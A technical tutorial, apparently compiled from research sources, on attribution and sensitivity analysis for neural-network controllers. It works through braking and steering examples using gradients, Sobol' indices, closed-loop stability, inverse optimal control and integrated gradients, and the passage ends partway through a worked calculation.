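# Integrated gradients and sensitivity analysis for neural-network controllers

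## Neural-network controllers and the question attribution answers

A neural-network controller is a neural network that maps a machine's observations to its next action. In a car, the observations may be the distance to the vehicle ahead or the pixels of a camera image, and the actions may be a braking command and a steering angle. In a walking robot, the network takes in joint positions and contact forces and outputs joint commands. Machine-learning researchers call the same function a policy. Control engineers have been interested in neural networks since at least the end of the 1980s, according to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Onder, Wahby and colleagues, 2025). The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic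 manipulation and power-system regulation among the applications where learned controllers have become common.

An engineer can read the rules of a hand-written controller, but a neural network's rule is encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights, and reading them reveals very little. Attribution methods offer a partial substitute. An attribution is a number for each input that measures how much the input contributed to one output, relative to a stated comparison. For example, attributions for a braking command could show how much of it came from the closing speed and how much from the short gap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced one such method, integrated gradients. Sensitivity analysis is simpler and measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly.

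A controller and the machine it drives form a closed loop. When a car's controller brakes, the car slows and the gap ahead changes, which changes the controller's next observation. Because each action affects later observations in this way, an explanation of one action can be correct and still leave the car's behaviour unexplained.

### How controllers learn, and what they read

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert's actions and the observations that preceded them, then adjust the network's weights until its actions are close to the expert's. The expert can be a human driver or an algorithm that is too slow to run on the machine. For example, *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that replace model predictive control, which solves a planning problem at every step.

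Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes value-based from policy-based methods. In value-based methods, the network estimates the total reward to expect from each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly. Anyone computing an attribution has to know which kind of method was used, because the network's output is a predicted reward in a value-based controller and an action or the probability of an action in a policy-based one. Where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as on public roads, training can proceed offline, from a fixed set of recorded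 experience.

Neither procedure checks why the network produces the right action. If brake lights and a shrinking gap always occur together in the recordings, a network can fit them equally well using either. Rewards are similarly incomplete. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, point out that designers optimise some behaviours directly, such as success rate or completion time, while collision avoidance and smooth motion typically emerge without anyone specifying them. Their method therefore uses repeated sampling to search for situations in which a robot controller shows a behaviour the user names, such as very jerky motion.

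A controller's inputs matter as much for the analysis as its training. With a dozen sensor measurements, every input has a name and a unit, and an attribution is a short table. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), for example, applies integrated gradients to a learned walking policy and obtains a value for each feedback signal at each time step. Attributions for camera images are harder to interpret. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020) explain in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* that deep networks can learn control directly from camera feeds and laser scans, which replaces the laborious hand-built steps that used to turn images into named quantities a person could read. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and none has a lasting meaning, since the same pixel can show a car in one frame and bare road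 in the next. The attribution becomes a heat map, and a person then has to judge what the bright patch shows.

### The gradient, with a small calculation

The gradient of a controller's output contains one slope for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed. These slopes are the controller's local sensitivities. A controller that outputs several actions has one gradient for each, and the table of these gradients is the Jacobian.

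A braking rule simple enough to work by hand can stand in for the network. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at speed v, with a gap d between them, and the controller commands the steady deceleration that would remove the closing speed exactly within the gap:

a = v² / (2d)

At v = 10 metres per second and d = 25 metres, the command is v²/(2d) = 100/50 = 2 metres per second squared. The slope with respect to closing speed is v/d = 0.4, and the slope with respect to the gap is −v²/(2d²) = −0.08. So one extra metre per second of closing speed should increase the braking by about 0.4, and one extra metre of gap should reduce it by about 0.08. Substituting the new values into the rule gives 2.42 for the faster approach and 1.92 for the longer gap. These differ slightly from the predictions because the rule is curved and a slope describes it only near one point. A real network has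 no such compact formula, but standard software computes its slopes by the same calculus, working backwards layer by layer.

### Three questions about one action

If the car has a braking limit of 8 metres per second squared and another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, with a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the rule would command 400/40 = 10 metres per second squared, but the limit holds the output at 8.

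Small changes to this input do not change the output. A slightly longer gap or a slightly slower approach still leaves the command at its limit, so both slopes are zero. Engineers call this condition saturation. A careless reader of the gradient would conclude that the car ahead had no effect on the command.

Asking what accounts for the output is a different question, and it can be answered only by comparison with a specified alternative. With the same gap and no closing speed, the command would have been 0. Only the speed differs, so it accounts for all 8 units of braking. With the same closing speed and a gap of 200 metres, the command would have been 1, so the gap accounts for 7 of the 8 units. The two answers are compatible because they compare the same command with different alternatives. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define attribution for an input relative to a baseline input.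 They liken this to the way people ordinarily assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence.

The closed loop can be unsafe even when the gradient is computed correctly and the attribution is sensible, as they are here. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the brakes respond at once, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to lose 20 metres per second of closing speed. This car has only 20 metres, so it strikes the other vehicle at about 9 metres per second, even though full braking was the best action available.

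The first two questions leave out much of what makes up a neural feedback system. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines such a system by eleven components, including the network, the possible starting states, the equations of motion, the disturbances, the time step, the time horizon and the set of unsafe states at each step. An attribution for a single action draws on the network and almost none of the other components. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether the whole closed loop is stable is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Engineers who need guarantees turn to formal verification, which tries to prove that a property holds for every state in a given region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* presents tools for this on the grounds that empirical testing alone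 cannot provide such guarantees for safety-critical use.

### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

Three related fields use "sensitivity" to mean different things. In small-change analysis, it means the slope from the calculation above.

In attribution theory, sensitivity is an axiom, a requirement that any acceptable method should meet. Sundararajan and colleagues state it in two parts. Under part (a), if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Under part (b), a variable that does not affect the function must receive zero. Their example for part (a) is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays constant. The slope at the input x = 2 is therefore zero, and a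 method that relies on the slope attributes none of the change to the only input. The gradient, which is sensitivity in the first sense, thus fails sensitivity in the second, as it also does for the car's saturated brake.

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* cites this failure as a reason to prefer integrated gradients for its walking robot, and concludes that the method picks out the feedback signals that are "truly relevant". That conclusion is stronger than the axiom supports. Part (a) rules out one kind of false zero, but it does not guarantee that the ranking of several signals is right or that the baseline was sensible.

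Classical control theory has a sensitivity function, which belongs to the loop. In Åström's lecture *Feedback Fundamentals* (2019) it is

S = 1 / (1 + PC)

where P describes how the machine responds to commands and C how the controller responds to errors, both frequency by frequency. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by S. A small proportional change in the machine, say from a heavier load, changes the closed-loop response by S times that proportion. If PC is 9 at some frequency, S is 0.1, and a machine that responds 10 per cent more strongly than expected alters the closed-loop response by only about 1 per cent.

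The sensitivity function S can fall as local sensitivity rises. A controller that reacts more steeply to errors has a larger gradient, and where that makes PC larger, it makes S smaller, which can make the machine steadier. However, lowering S at one frequency tends to raise it at another, which Åström calls the water-bed effect. The formula for S assumes linear behaviour, so for a neural network it holds only approximately, around one operating point. The terms "local sensitivity", "sensitivity axiom" and "sensitivity function" distinguish the three senses of sensitivity.

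Åström's lecture also warns against judging a control loop by a single curve. In its example, the machine runs away if left alone, and the controller contains a factor that exactly cancels the runaway term. The system is still unstable, because a constant push on the machine makes the output grow without limit. Most people would not see this in the plot they would inspect, which shows the output moving smoothly to its new value after the operator changes the target.

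### Justified trust

People can trust a machine for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Lewis and colleagues recount an experiment in which participants followed a visibly malfunctioning robot out of a smoke-filled room, some of them into closets, instead of following the exit signs. Researchers who study automation treat trust as an attitude. Omeiza and Kunze, in their automotive guidance *2.8 Explainability*, define it as the attitude that an automated system will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In a user study they describe, only the group that received explanations of why the car had not acted differently made more positive comments about trust after the experience, though these comments reflect how participants felt rather than how well the car drives.

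Jacovi et al. (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a system's capacity to keep a stated contract. The contract must be explicit and specific to a context, for example "stops for pedestrians in daylight below 50 kilometres per hour". Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to measure people's trust, make the system worse or better, and measure again. If the trust came from a polished interface, damaging the system will leave it unchanged. A heat map can produce trust in the same way, and the same test applies to it.

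*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) observes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Someone may rely on a good system because of its attractive casing, so that their trust matches the system's quality but isn't caused by it. That is not enough for an engineer or a regulator who must defend a decision. Justified trust therefore means reliance that matches the evidence for how well the system performs in the stated conditions. Relying on the system too little also fails this standard, and *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) lists both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust as things to avoid.

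Many studies do not yet measure trust in a way that matches these definitions. Many still ask participants for one overall rating of trust, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), although calibration concerns whether reliance rises and falls with the system's actual capability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes other studies that count how often people follow the system's advice. This count measures reliance, but it is evidence of justified reliance only when the researchers also vary the quality of the advice.

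Evidence about how a controller behaves in a car or an aircraft usually comes from testing, which covers only the conditions that occurred. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who hears that an autonomous car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. Most of those miles may have been easy to drive. The passenger needs to know how the car acts in the few states where the choice of action matters greatly, such as when the vehicle in front brakes hard. If she finds out only when the car reaches such a state, it may be too late to recover.

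Attribution seems to offer a basis for trust that a mileage figure cannot. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish extrinsic trust, which rests on a system's observed behaviour, from intrinsic trust, which rests on its reasoning. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the match between test conditions and later use. Intrinsic trust requires that a person correctly understand the system's actual reasoning process and that this process agree with what the person already has grounds to consider sound. The hope is that a controller that performs well for the right reasons will also perform well in untested conditions.

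Lewis and colleagues retell a well-known failure in image classification that makes the hope plausible. A classifier trained on pictures that showed wolves only against snow mistook a wolf on bare ground for a dog. Tests on more snowy pictures would not have exposed the fault, but a faithful attribution, one that matches what the network actually depends on, could have shown that the classifier relied on the snow. Inferring safety from a good attribution is harder than inferring a fault from a bad one, because a controller may depend on the car ahead, as it should, and still brake too late.

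## Measuring how sensitive a controller is to each input

To find out which inputs a controller responds to, an engineer can start with its Jacobian, the table of its local sensitivities. The hard decisions are which output to differentiate, what units to use and which states to include, and any of these decisions can change which input ranks first.

### A braking controller to work with

A small braking controller makes each step easy to check by hand. It reads the closing speed v in metres per second and the gap d in metres, and computes a score:

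z = 0.1v − 0.02d

The brake command equals z, limited to the range from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). Two ReLU units compute this exactly, as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so the controller is a tiny neural network.

At v = 10 and d = 20, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The slopes are 0.1 per metre per second of closing speed and −0.02 per metre of gap. At v = 20 and d = 20, the score is 1.6, but the command saturates at 1, so both slopes are zero. The brake would begin to ease only if the closing speed fell by more than 6 metres per second or the gap grew by more than 30 metres. Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up slopes along a path from a baseline.

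### Computing and scaling the Jacobian

The first step is to choose which output to differentiate. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning output a probability distribution instead of a single action. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. Each network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a motor voltage, and during training the voltage is drawn at random from that distribution. In the laboratory they applied the mean and ignored the standard deviation, so the mean is the output to differentiate. If a limit follows the network, as in the braking controller, the engineer also has to choose whether to differentiate the output before or after the limit. The braking controller's slopes are 0.1 and −0.02 in every state before the limit, but after it they are zero whenever the brake is fully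 on or fully off.

The second step is to differentiate the controller. Automatic differentiation, the standard software method, computes one action's slopes for all inputs at once. This takes at most about six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, according to Kucherenko and Song's *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (2016). A few slopes are worth checking by changing an input slightly and running the controller again. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope jumps: at z = 1, the braking controller's slope for speed is 0.1 on one side and 0 on the other. Kinks can also cause errors in faster numerical methods. Xu and Tran tried one that adds a tiny imaginary number to a parameter and calculates the slope from the result. It ran up to five times faster than automatic differentiation, but it assumes a smooth function,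 and its errors were much larger when the simulation included a ReLU controller.

The third step is to scale the slopes, because slopes with different units cannot be compared directly. Measuring the gap in kilometres instead of metres would change its slope from −0.02 to −20 without changing the car's behaviour. The usual remedy is to multiply each slope by the typical spread of its input. If closing speed typically varies by 5 metres per second and the gap by 30 metres, the scaled slopes are 0.5 and −0.6. The gap now ranks above the closing speed, although its raw slope was five times smaller.

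The scaled ranking depends on the driving conditions in which the spreads are measured. In city traffic where gaps vary by only 10 metres, the gap's scaled slope would be −0.2 and speed would rank first again. Many networks receive inputs that earlier code has already divided by a typical spread, and scaling those slopes again would be a mistake. A scaled slope is also accurate only if the controller stays linear over the whole spread. From a command of 0.6, an extra 5 metres per second would add 0.5 if the controller were linear, but the brake reaches its limit after adding 0.4.

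### Averaging over many states

A Jacobian describes the controller at one state, so engineers usually average it over many states. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues did this in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) for a learned controller of factory air compressors. They generated 800 random states, each containing the normalised air pressure, demand forecast and current compressor output levels, then averaged the absolute value of each Jacobian entry. Pressure ranked first in all four versions of the system they tested.

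Taking absolute values stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, but it also discards the direction of the response, which is often the easiest thing to check. For example, a car that brakes harder as the gap grows has a fault, whatever the size of the slope. The average can also hide saturation. If the braking controller is at full braking in half the sampled states and unsaturated in the rest, its mean absolute slopes are 0.05 and 0.01, the same as those of a controller that responds half as strongly everywhere. Reporting the share of saturated states distinguishes the two cases.

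The choice of states over which sensitivity is averaged matters as much as the formula. Random states include combinations that never occur in operation, while recorded driving is mostly routine. Either average can be a poor measure of sensitivity during emergency braking, so emergency states need to be averaged separately.

Studies of whole trained controllers often combine several sensitivity measures. Bezold and colleagues supplemented the slopes with sweeps, raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity while holding the pressure at each of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar. With one compressor, the controller's output rose smoothly. With three, it jumped at the points where another machine switched on, and slopes measured on either side of a jump would barely show it. They also compared the slopes with Shapley values, which average an input's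 contribution over every order in which the inputs can be switched from a baseline to their actual values. The two rankings largely agreed, but in one version a compressor's level ranked above the nearest demand forecast by Shapley value and below it by slope.

### Shares of variance

Variance-based analysis covers the inputs' whole range instead of small changes around each state. It divides the variance of the command into shares that belong to individual inputs and to combinations of inputs. The shares are known as Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For a command Y and an input xᵢ, the two standard indices are

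Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | xᵢ] is the average command when xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the command's variance that xᵢ explains alone. The total index Tᵢ also includes the share from every interaction involving xᵢ.

If speed and gap vary independently, speed contributes (0.1 × 5)² = 0.25 to the variance of the braking controller's score, and the gap contributes (0.02 × 30)² = 0.36. Each input's share is its squared scaled slope divided by the total, 0.61, which gives about 41 per cent for speed and 59 per cent for the gap. The same shares apply to the brake command as long as it stays unsaturated, although with spreads this wide it would often reach a limit.

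A smaller set of states shows the effect of the limit. Suppose the closing speed is 10 or 20 metres per second and the gap is 20 or 40 metres, with all four combinations equally likely. At the lower speed, the command is 0.6 for the short gap and 0.2 for the long one. At the higher speed, it is 1 for both. The variance of the four commands is 0.11. Speed alone explains 0.09 of it, or 82 per cent, and the gap alone explains 0.01, or 9 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent is an interaction, because the gap affects the command only at the lower speed. The total indices are therefore 91 per cent for speed and 18 per cent for the gap, which add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction.

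For a larger network, engineers estimate the indices by sampling. They draw two independent sets of N states. For each input, they copy the first set and replace only that input's values with those from the second. To estimate the total index, they divide half the mean squared difference between the original and altered commands by the variance of the commands. Estimating both indices for k inputs takes N(k + 2) runs of the controller. With 12 sensors and N = 1,000, that is 14,000 runs, which a small network completes quickly. A camera image with 10,000 pixels would need about 10 million runs, and swapping single pixels between images produces images that a camera would not record.

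Swapping values also assumes that the inputs are independent, but in traffic they often aren't. Drivers who follow closely usually match the speed of the car ahead. Swapped data could combine a gap of 3 metres with a closing speed of 30 metres per second, and the controller's behaviour in that near-impossible state would count towards the result.

Kucherenko and Song survey a cheaper approach that connects Sobol' indices to slopes. Let νᵢ be the average of the squared slope for input i, and σᵢ² the variance of that input. If the inputs are independent and follow normal distributions, then

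Tᵢ ≤ σᵢ²νᵢ / Var(Y)

An engineer can therefore discard an input whose bound is close to zero without computing its Sobol' index. The bound is exact for the braking score, at 41 and 59 per cent, because the score is linear. In general it can be loose, because one narrow, very steep region in a controller can give an input a large average squared slope even if that input causes little of the overall variation. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) accordingly treats slope-based measures as suitable for screening inputs but not for ranking them.

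*Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) also applies Sobol' indices usefully, to a learned controller inside a scientific simulation. The network's inputs are the amounts of swirling motion at each length scale of a simulated flow, and it adjusts a coefficient that represents the effect of eddies too small to simulate. Both indices were highest for the largest scales, followed by the smallest scales that the simulation could represent, while the scales in between had little effect. This fits the physics, since the largest scales hold more than 92 per cent of the kinetic energy and the smallest exchange energy with the missing eddies. However, the amounts of motion at neighbouring scales tend to rise and fall together, so the independence assumption needs checking here too.

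### Changes large enough to matter

Finite-perturbation analysis changes an input by a realistic amount and records the difference in the output. This simple intervention requires no gradient and can detect an effect beyond a saturated region if the change is large enough. For example, from the saturated state at v = 20 and d = 20, reducing the closing speed by 10 metres per second lowers the brake command from 1 to 0.6, but reducing it by 5 has no effect.

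Changing one input at a time can miss joint effects. From the same state, reducing the speed by 5 metres per second leaves the command at 1, and so does increasing the gap by 30 metres. Making both changes lowers it to 0.5. An engineer who varied each input separately by its typical spread would conclude that neither mattered.

An older case from autonomous driving shows how much the results depend on the design of the test. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, two networks from 2020 and 2021 that predict where nearby road users will go. The study perturbed each input by half its range in the data (40 metres for position) and measured the percentage increase in prediction error. Changing the recorded motion of vehicles increased the error by far the most, by a mean of about 17,200 per cent for Trajectron++ and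 12,600 per cent for AgentFormer. Almost all of this increase came from the most recent position and velocity.

Much of this result comes from the design of the two systems. Trajectron++ starts each predicted path at the latest measured state, and AgentFormer uses the latest state to convert its predictions into map coordinates. Moving the latest position by 40 metres therefore shifts the whole predicted path, whatever the network has learned. When Gibson and colleagues left Trajectron++'s starting state unperturbed, the median increase in error was 83.4 per cent for motion history and 85.5 per cent for map images, so the large difference disappeared.

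Measuring error as a percentage increase also inflated the figures, because the percentage can be very large when the original error is small. In one AgentFormer prediction, the error grew from about 0.1 metres to 1 metre, an increase of 974 per cent. Prediction error also does not measure how the car will behave, so Gibson and colleagues connected Trajectron++ to a simple planner and replayed one recorded scene. When they set the latest velocity to zero, the planner brought the car to an abrupt stop from 17.6 metres per second.

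### The Jacobian as feedback gain

In control engineering, a gain is a number that multiplies a measured error to produce a correction. Near a steady operating point, the Jacobian of a neural controller is a table of gains. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, show how it enters the closed loop. In simplified notation,

A = F + GJ

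where F describes how the machine moves by itself, G describes how actions affect it, and J is the network's Jacobian. The matrix A determines how small deviations from the operating point develop. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the deviations die out and the loop is locally stable. Since F and G belong to the machine, J alone cannot settle the question.

A steering controller gives a concrete case. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and h its heading error in radians. The controller sets the yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns, in radians per second:

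yaw rate = −0.02y − 0.9h

At forward speed V, a small heading error moves the car sideways at a rate of V × h. Combining the two relations gives

y″ + 0.9y′ + 0.02Vy = 0

where y′ is the car's sideways speed and y″ its sideways acceleration. This is the equation of a damped spring whose stiffness grows with speed. Its damping ratio, 0.9 / (2√(0.02V)), measures how quickly oscillations fade compared with how fast they occur.

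| Forward speed | Damping ratio | Overshoot from 1 metre off centre | Delay at which steering becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.71 | 4 cm | 1.16 s |
| 40 m/s | 0.50 | 16 cm | 0.80 s |

The controller's slopes are −0.02 and −0.9 in both rows. At the higher speed, the car swings four times as far past the lane centre and tolerates less delay between measurement and action. Forward speed is not an input to this controller, so no analysis of its inputs could reveal the difference.

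Izzo and colleagues found large differences of this kind between networks trained for the same task. They trained 27 networks on 11.8 million state-action pairs to imitate optimal flight of a simulated quadcopter, and all 27 were stable near hover. Two networks had almost the same average error, 0.0061 and 0.0064, but one became unstable at a delay of 0.032 seconds and the other at 0.091 seconds. The networks with a single hidden layer imitated the optimal actions worst and tolerated the longest delays, about 0.13 to 0.14 seconds. Imitation accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much delay a network could tolerate.

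The stability check has to be done at the state where the closed loop actually comes to rest, because a network may hold the machine slightly away from its intended target. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) finds this state with a root-finding algorithm before testing the eigenvalues. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021), networks met this minimum requirement only after long training on a large data set.

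The machine may also differ from the model used in training. Xu and Tran trained one pendulum controller on a detailed model and another on a simplified model that omitted friction. Both controllers worked in simulation. On the real pendulum, the controller from the simplified model failed in three of five trials and shook the cart in the other two. The controller from the detailed model recovered even from taps that tilted the pendulum by about 14 degrees.

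To explain the failure, they measured how strongly each closed loop responded to changes in 12 physical parameters. Cart friction ranked fifth for the controller that failed and ninth for the one that worked. They conclude that omitting this friction was probably one of the main causes. The ranking supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, and retraining with only the cart friction restored would be a more direct test. Their simulations confirm that the controllers differ in robustness. On the detailed model, the controller that failed stabilised the pendulum from about 20 per cent of the sampled starting states, compared with about 57 per cent for the one that worked.

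Eigenvalues describe only small deviations, and simulations cover only the starting states tried. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes a way to cover the states in between. The method represents sets of trajectories with polynomials and calculates strict bounds on quantities such as the closest approach between two spacecraft.

### Inferring what a controller seems to minimise

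A list of sensitivities gives the strength of each response but not the trade-off behind it. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, use inverse optimal control to estimate that trade-off. Ordinary optimal control starts from a cost and finds the best actions. The inverse method starts from observed actions and finds a cost for which they would be best. The cost has the form

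sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where x contains the deviations from the target and u the control actions. The weights in Q penalise deviations, and those in R penalise effort. The engineer records the closed loop near one operating point and, if necessary, fits a linear model of the machine to the data. An optimisation program then searches for the weights whose optimal trajectories come closest to the recorded ones.

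For the steering controller, suppose typical errors are 0.5 metres in position and 0.05 radians in heading. The scaled slopes are then 0.010 and 0.045, so the controller responds 4.5 times as strongly to heading. If the weight on squared yaw rate is 1, the equations of optimal control give a weight of 0.02² = 0.0004 on squared lateral error and 0.9² − 0.04V on squared heading error. At a speed V of 20 metres per second, the heading weight is 0.01. Typical errors then add 0.0001 to the inferred cost function for position and 0.000025 for heading, so it penalises position four times as much. The strong response to heading mainly damps the car's return to the lane centre.

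At 40 metres per second, the same formula gives a heading weight of −0.79, which would reward the car for pointing the wrong way. No cost of this form with sensible weights makes the steering rule optimal at that speed. A fitting program would still return the best-fitting weights it could find, so the engineer needs to check that these weights reproduce the recorded motion.

Porcari and colleagues made this comparison in tests on model predictive controllers whose weights they had set themselves. In the first test, the designer's weights on two state variables were 0.3 and 0.1. When the controller planned ten steps ahead, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112. When it planned five steps ahead, the method recovered 0.014 and 0.041, which reversed the order and made both weights small relative to control effort. The recovered weights reproduced the controller's motion better than the designer's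 weights did. With the shorter planning horizon, the controller behaved as though it had a different objective from the one its designer had specified.

Their second test, on a pendulum, shows that the inferred weights depend on the form of cost allowed. Near the upright position, the method gave weights of 11.7 on angle and 28.3 on angular speed, with a large term coupling the two. When they ruled out coupling, the weights became 63.9 and 49.0, and angle ranked first. The version with coupling fits the motion better, but it is almost exactly a single penalty on 3.4 × angle + 5.3 × angular speed, so its weights don't rank the two separately. Like slopes, the weights have units and need scaling before comparison.

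The method identifies only the ratio of Q to R, because doubling every weight leaves the best actions unchanged. Porcari and colleagues also did not test it on a neural network, and its linear model holds only near the chosen operating point. The method is harder to extend to strongly nonlinear machines because it relies on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. According to *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025), methods based on these conditions may, for nonlinear systems, recover a cost for which the observed behaviour is only locally optimal, meaning better than similar behaviour but possibly worse than a very different strategy.

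## Computing integrated gradients for one control decision

Integrated gradients can explain even a saturated command because they compare the current input with a baseline, such as an empty road, and divide the change in output among the inputs. The engineer chooses an output and a baseline, integrates the output's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the current input, and checks that the attributions sum to the change in output.

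### Choosing the number to explain

Integrated gradients explain one number at a time. If the controller outputs a continuous command, such as a braking level or a steering angle, that number can be the command. The attributions then measure how much each input contributed to the difference between this command and the command at the baseline. A controller that both brakes and steers needs a separate calculation for each command.

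Many controllers instead score each action on a list and take the highest-scoring one. Integrated gradients cannot explain the choice directly, because the choice jumps from one action to another and has zero slope everywhere else. The chosen action's score has usable slopes, but attributing that score to the inputs can misstate how much each one mattered to the choice. Suppose the score for braking is 0.3v − 0.02d and the score for continuing is 0.2v, where v is the closing speed in metres per second and d the gap in metres. As the situation changes from v = 0 and d = 100 to v = 20 and d = 20, the braking score rises by 7.6. Speed contributes 6 of this and the gap 1.6, so speed seems to account for 79 per cent.

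However, the higher speed also adds 4 to the score for continuing, so 4 points of its contribution to the braking score have no influence on the choice. The braking score minus the continuing score is 0.1v − 0.02d. This difference rises by 3.6, of which speed contributes 2 and the gap 1.6, so speed's share falls to 56 per cent. Attributing the difference explains why the controller brakes instead of continuing, which is usually what people want to know. With more than two actions, the alternative must be specified, since the reasons for braking instead of continuing may differ from those for braking instead of swerving.

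Some networks convert their scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it removes the part they share, but a probability saturates near 0 and 1 and combines all the alternatives in one number. Sundararajan and colleagues explained softmax probabilities for their image classifier, while Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, explained the scores before the softmax.

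A value-based controller's scores are predictions of future reward, and attributing a single score can give a misleading sign. Suppose that on an empty road, used as the baseline, the network predicts a reward of 10 for continuing and 9 for braking. When a car cuts in, the predictions fall to −10 for continuing and −2 for braking. The attributions for braking explain the drop in its predicted reward and sum to −11, so the car ahead appears to count against braking. But the controller brakes because the advantage of braking over continuing has risen from −1 to 8. Attributing the difference between the two predictions explains this choice, and those attributions sum to 9.

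Other driving systems output a planned trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds. An engineer can reduce it to one number by adding up the squared distances between its points and those of a fixed reference trajectory, such as the plan for the baseline input. The attributions then measure how much each input moved the plan away from the reference. They do not distinguish a left swerve from an equal right swerve, so if direction matters, a signed quantity such as the sideways position after two seconds is a better choice. If the planner switches abruptly between two routes, the gradients miss the jump, and the attributions will not sum to the change in the summed squared distance.

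### The formula and the procedure

For an output F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and all inputs change proportionally. The integral is the average slope for input i along this line. Each attribution is the change in an input multiplied by its average slope, so it has the same unit as the output. For example, multiplying the slope for the gap, in braking per metre, by the change in the gap, in metres, gives an amount of braking. Measuring the gap in kilometres would give the same amount. This avoids the scaling problem that makes raw slopes hard to compare.

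The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Let g(α) be the output at fraction α of the path from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the rate of change of g is the sum, over all inputs, of the output's slope with respect to each input times that input's total change. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the sum of the attributions. The integral also equals g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

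A computer replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

This is a right-endpoint sum, because it includes the actual input (k = m) but not the baseline (k = 0). In pseudocode:

```
function integrated_gradients(F, x, baseline, m):
    total = 0 for every input
    for k = 1 to m:
        point = baseline + (k / m) * (x - baseline)
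        total = total + gradient of F at point
    attribution = (x - baseline) * total / m
    error = sum(attribution) - (F(x) - F(baseline))
    return attribution, error
```

The function F has to include every operation between the inputs and the chosen number, such as limiting the command or subtracting one score from another. If the controller has a memory of earlier observations, the stored values are inputs too, and the engineer has to decide whether to compute attributions for them or hold them fixed.

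### Full braking compared with an empty road

At v = 20 and d = 20, the braking controller's score, 0.1v − 0.02d, is 1.6, so its command is saturated at 1. The baseline is an empty road, represented by a closing speed of 0 and a gap of 100 metres, which could be the limit of the sensor's range. The score there is −2 and the command is 0, so the attributions must sum to 1. Other baselines would give different attributions.

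At fraction α of the path, the speed is 20α and the gap is 100 − 80α. Substituting these into the score gives

z = 3.6α − 2

The score passes 0 at α = 0.556, where the speed is 11.1 metres per second and the gap is 55.6 metres. It passes 1 at α = 0.833, where the speed is 16.7 metres per second and the gap is 33.3 metres. The command responds to its inputs only between these two points, because the brake is off before the first and fully on after the second.

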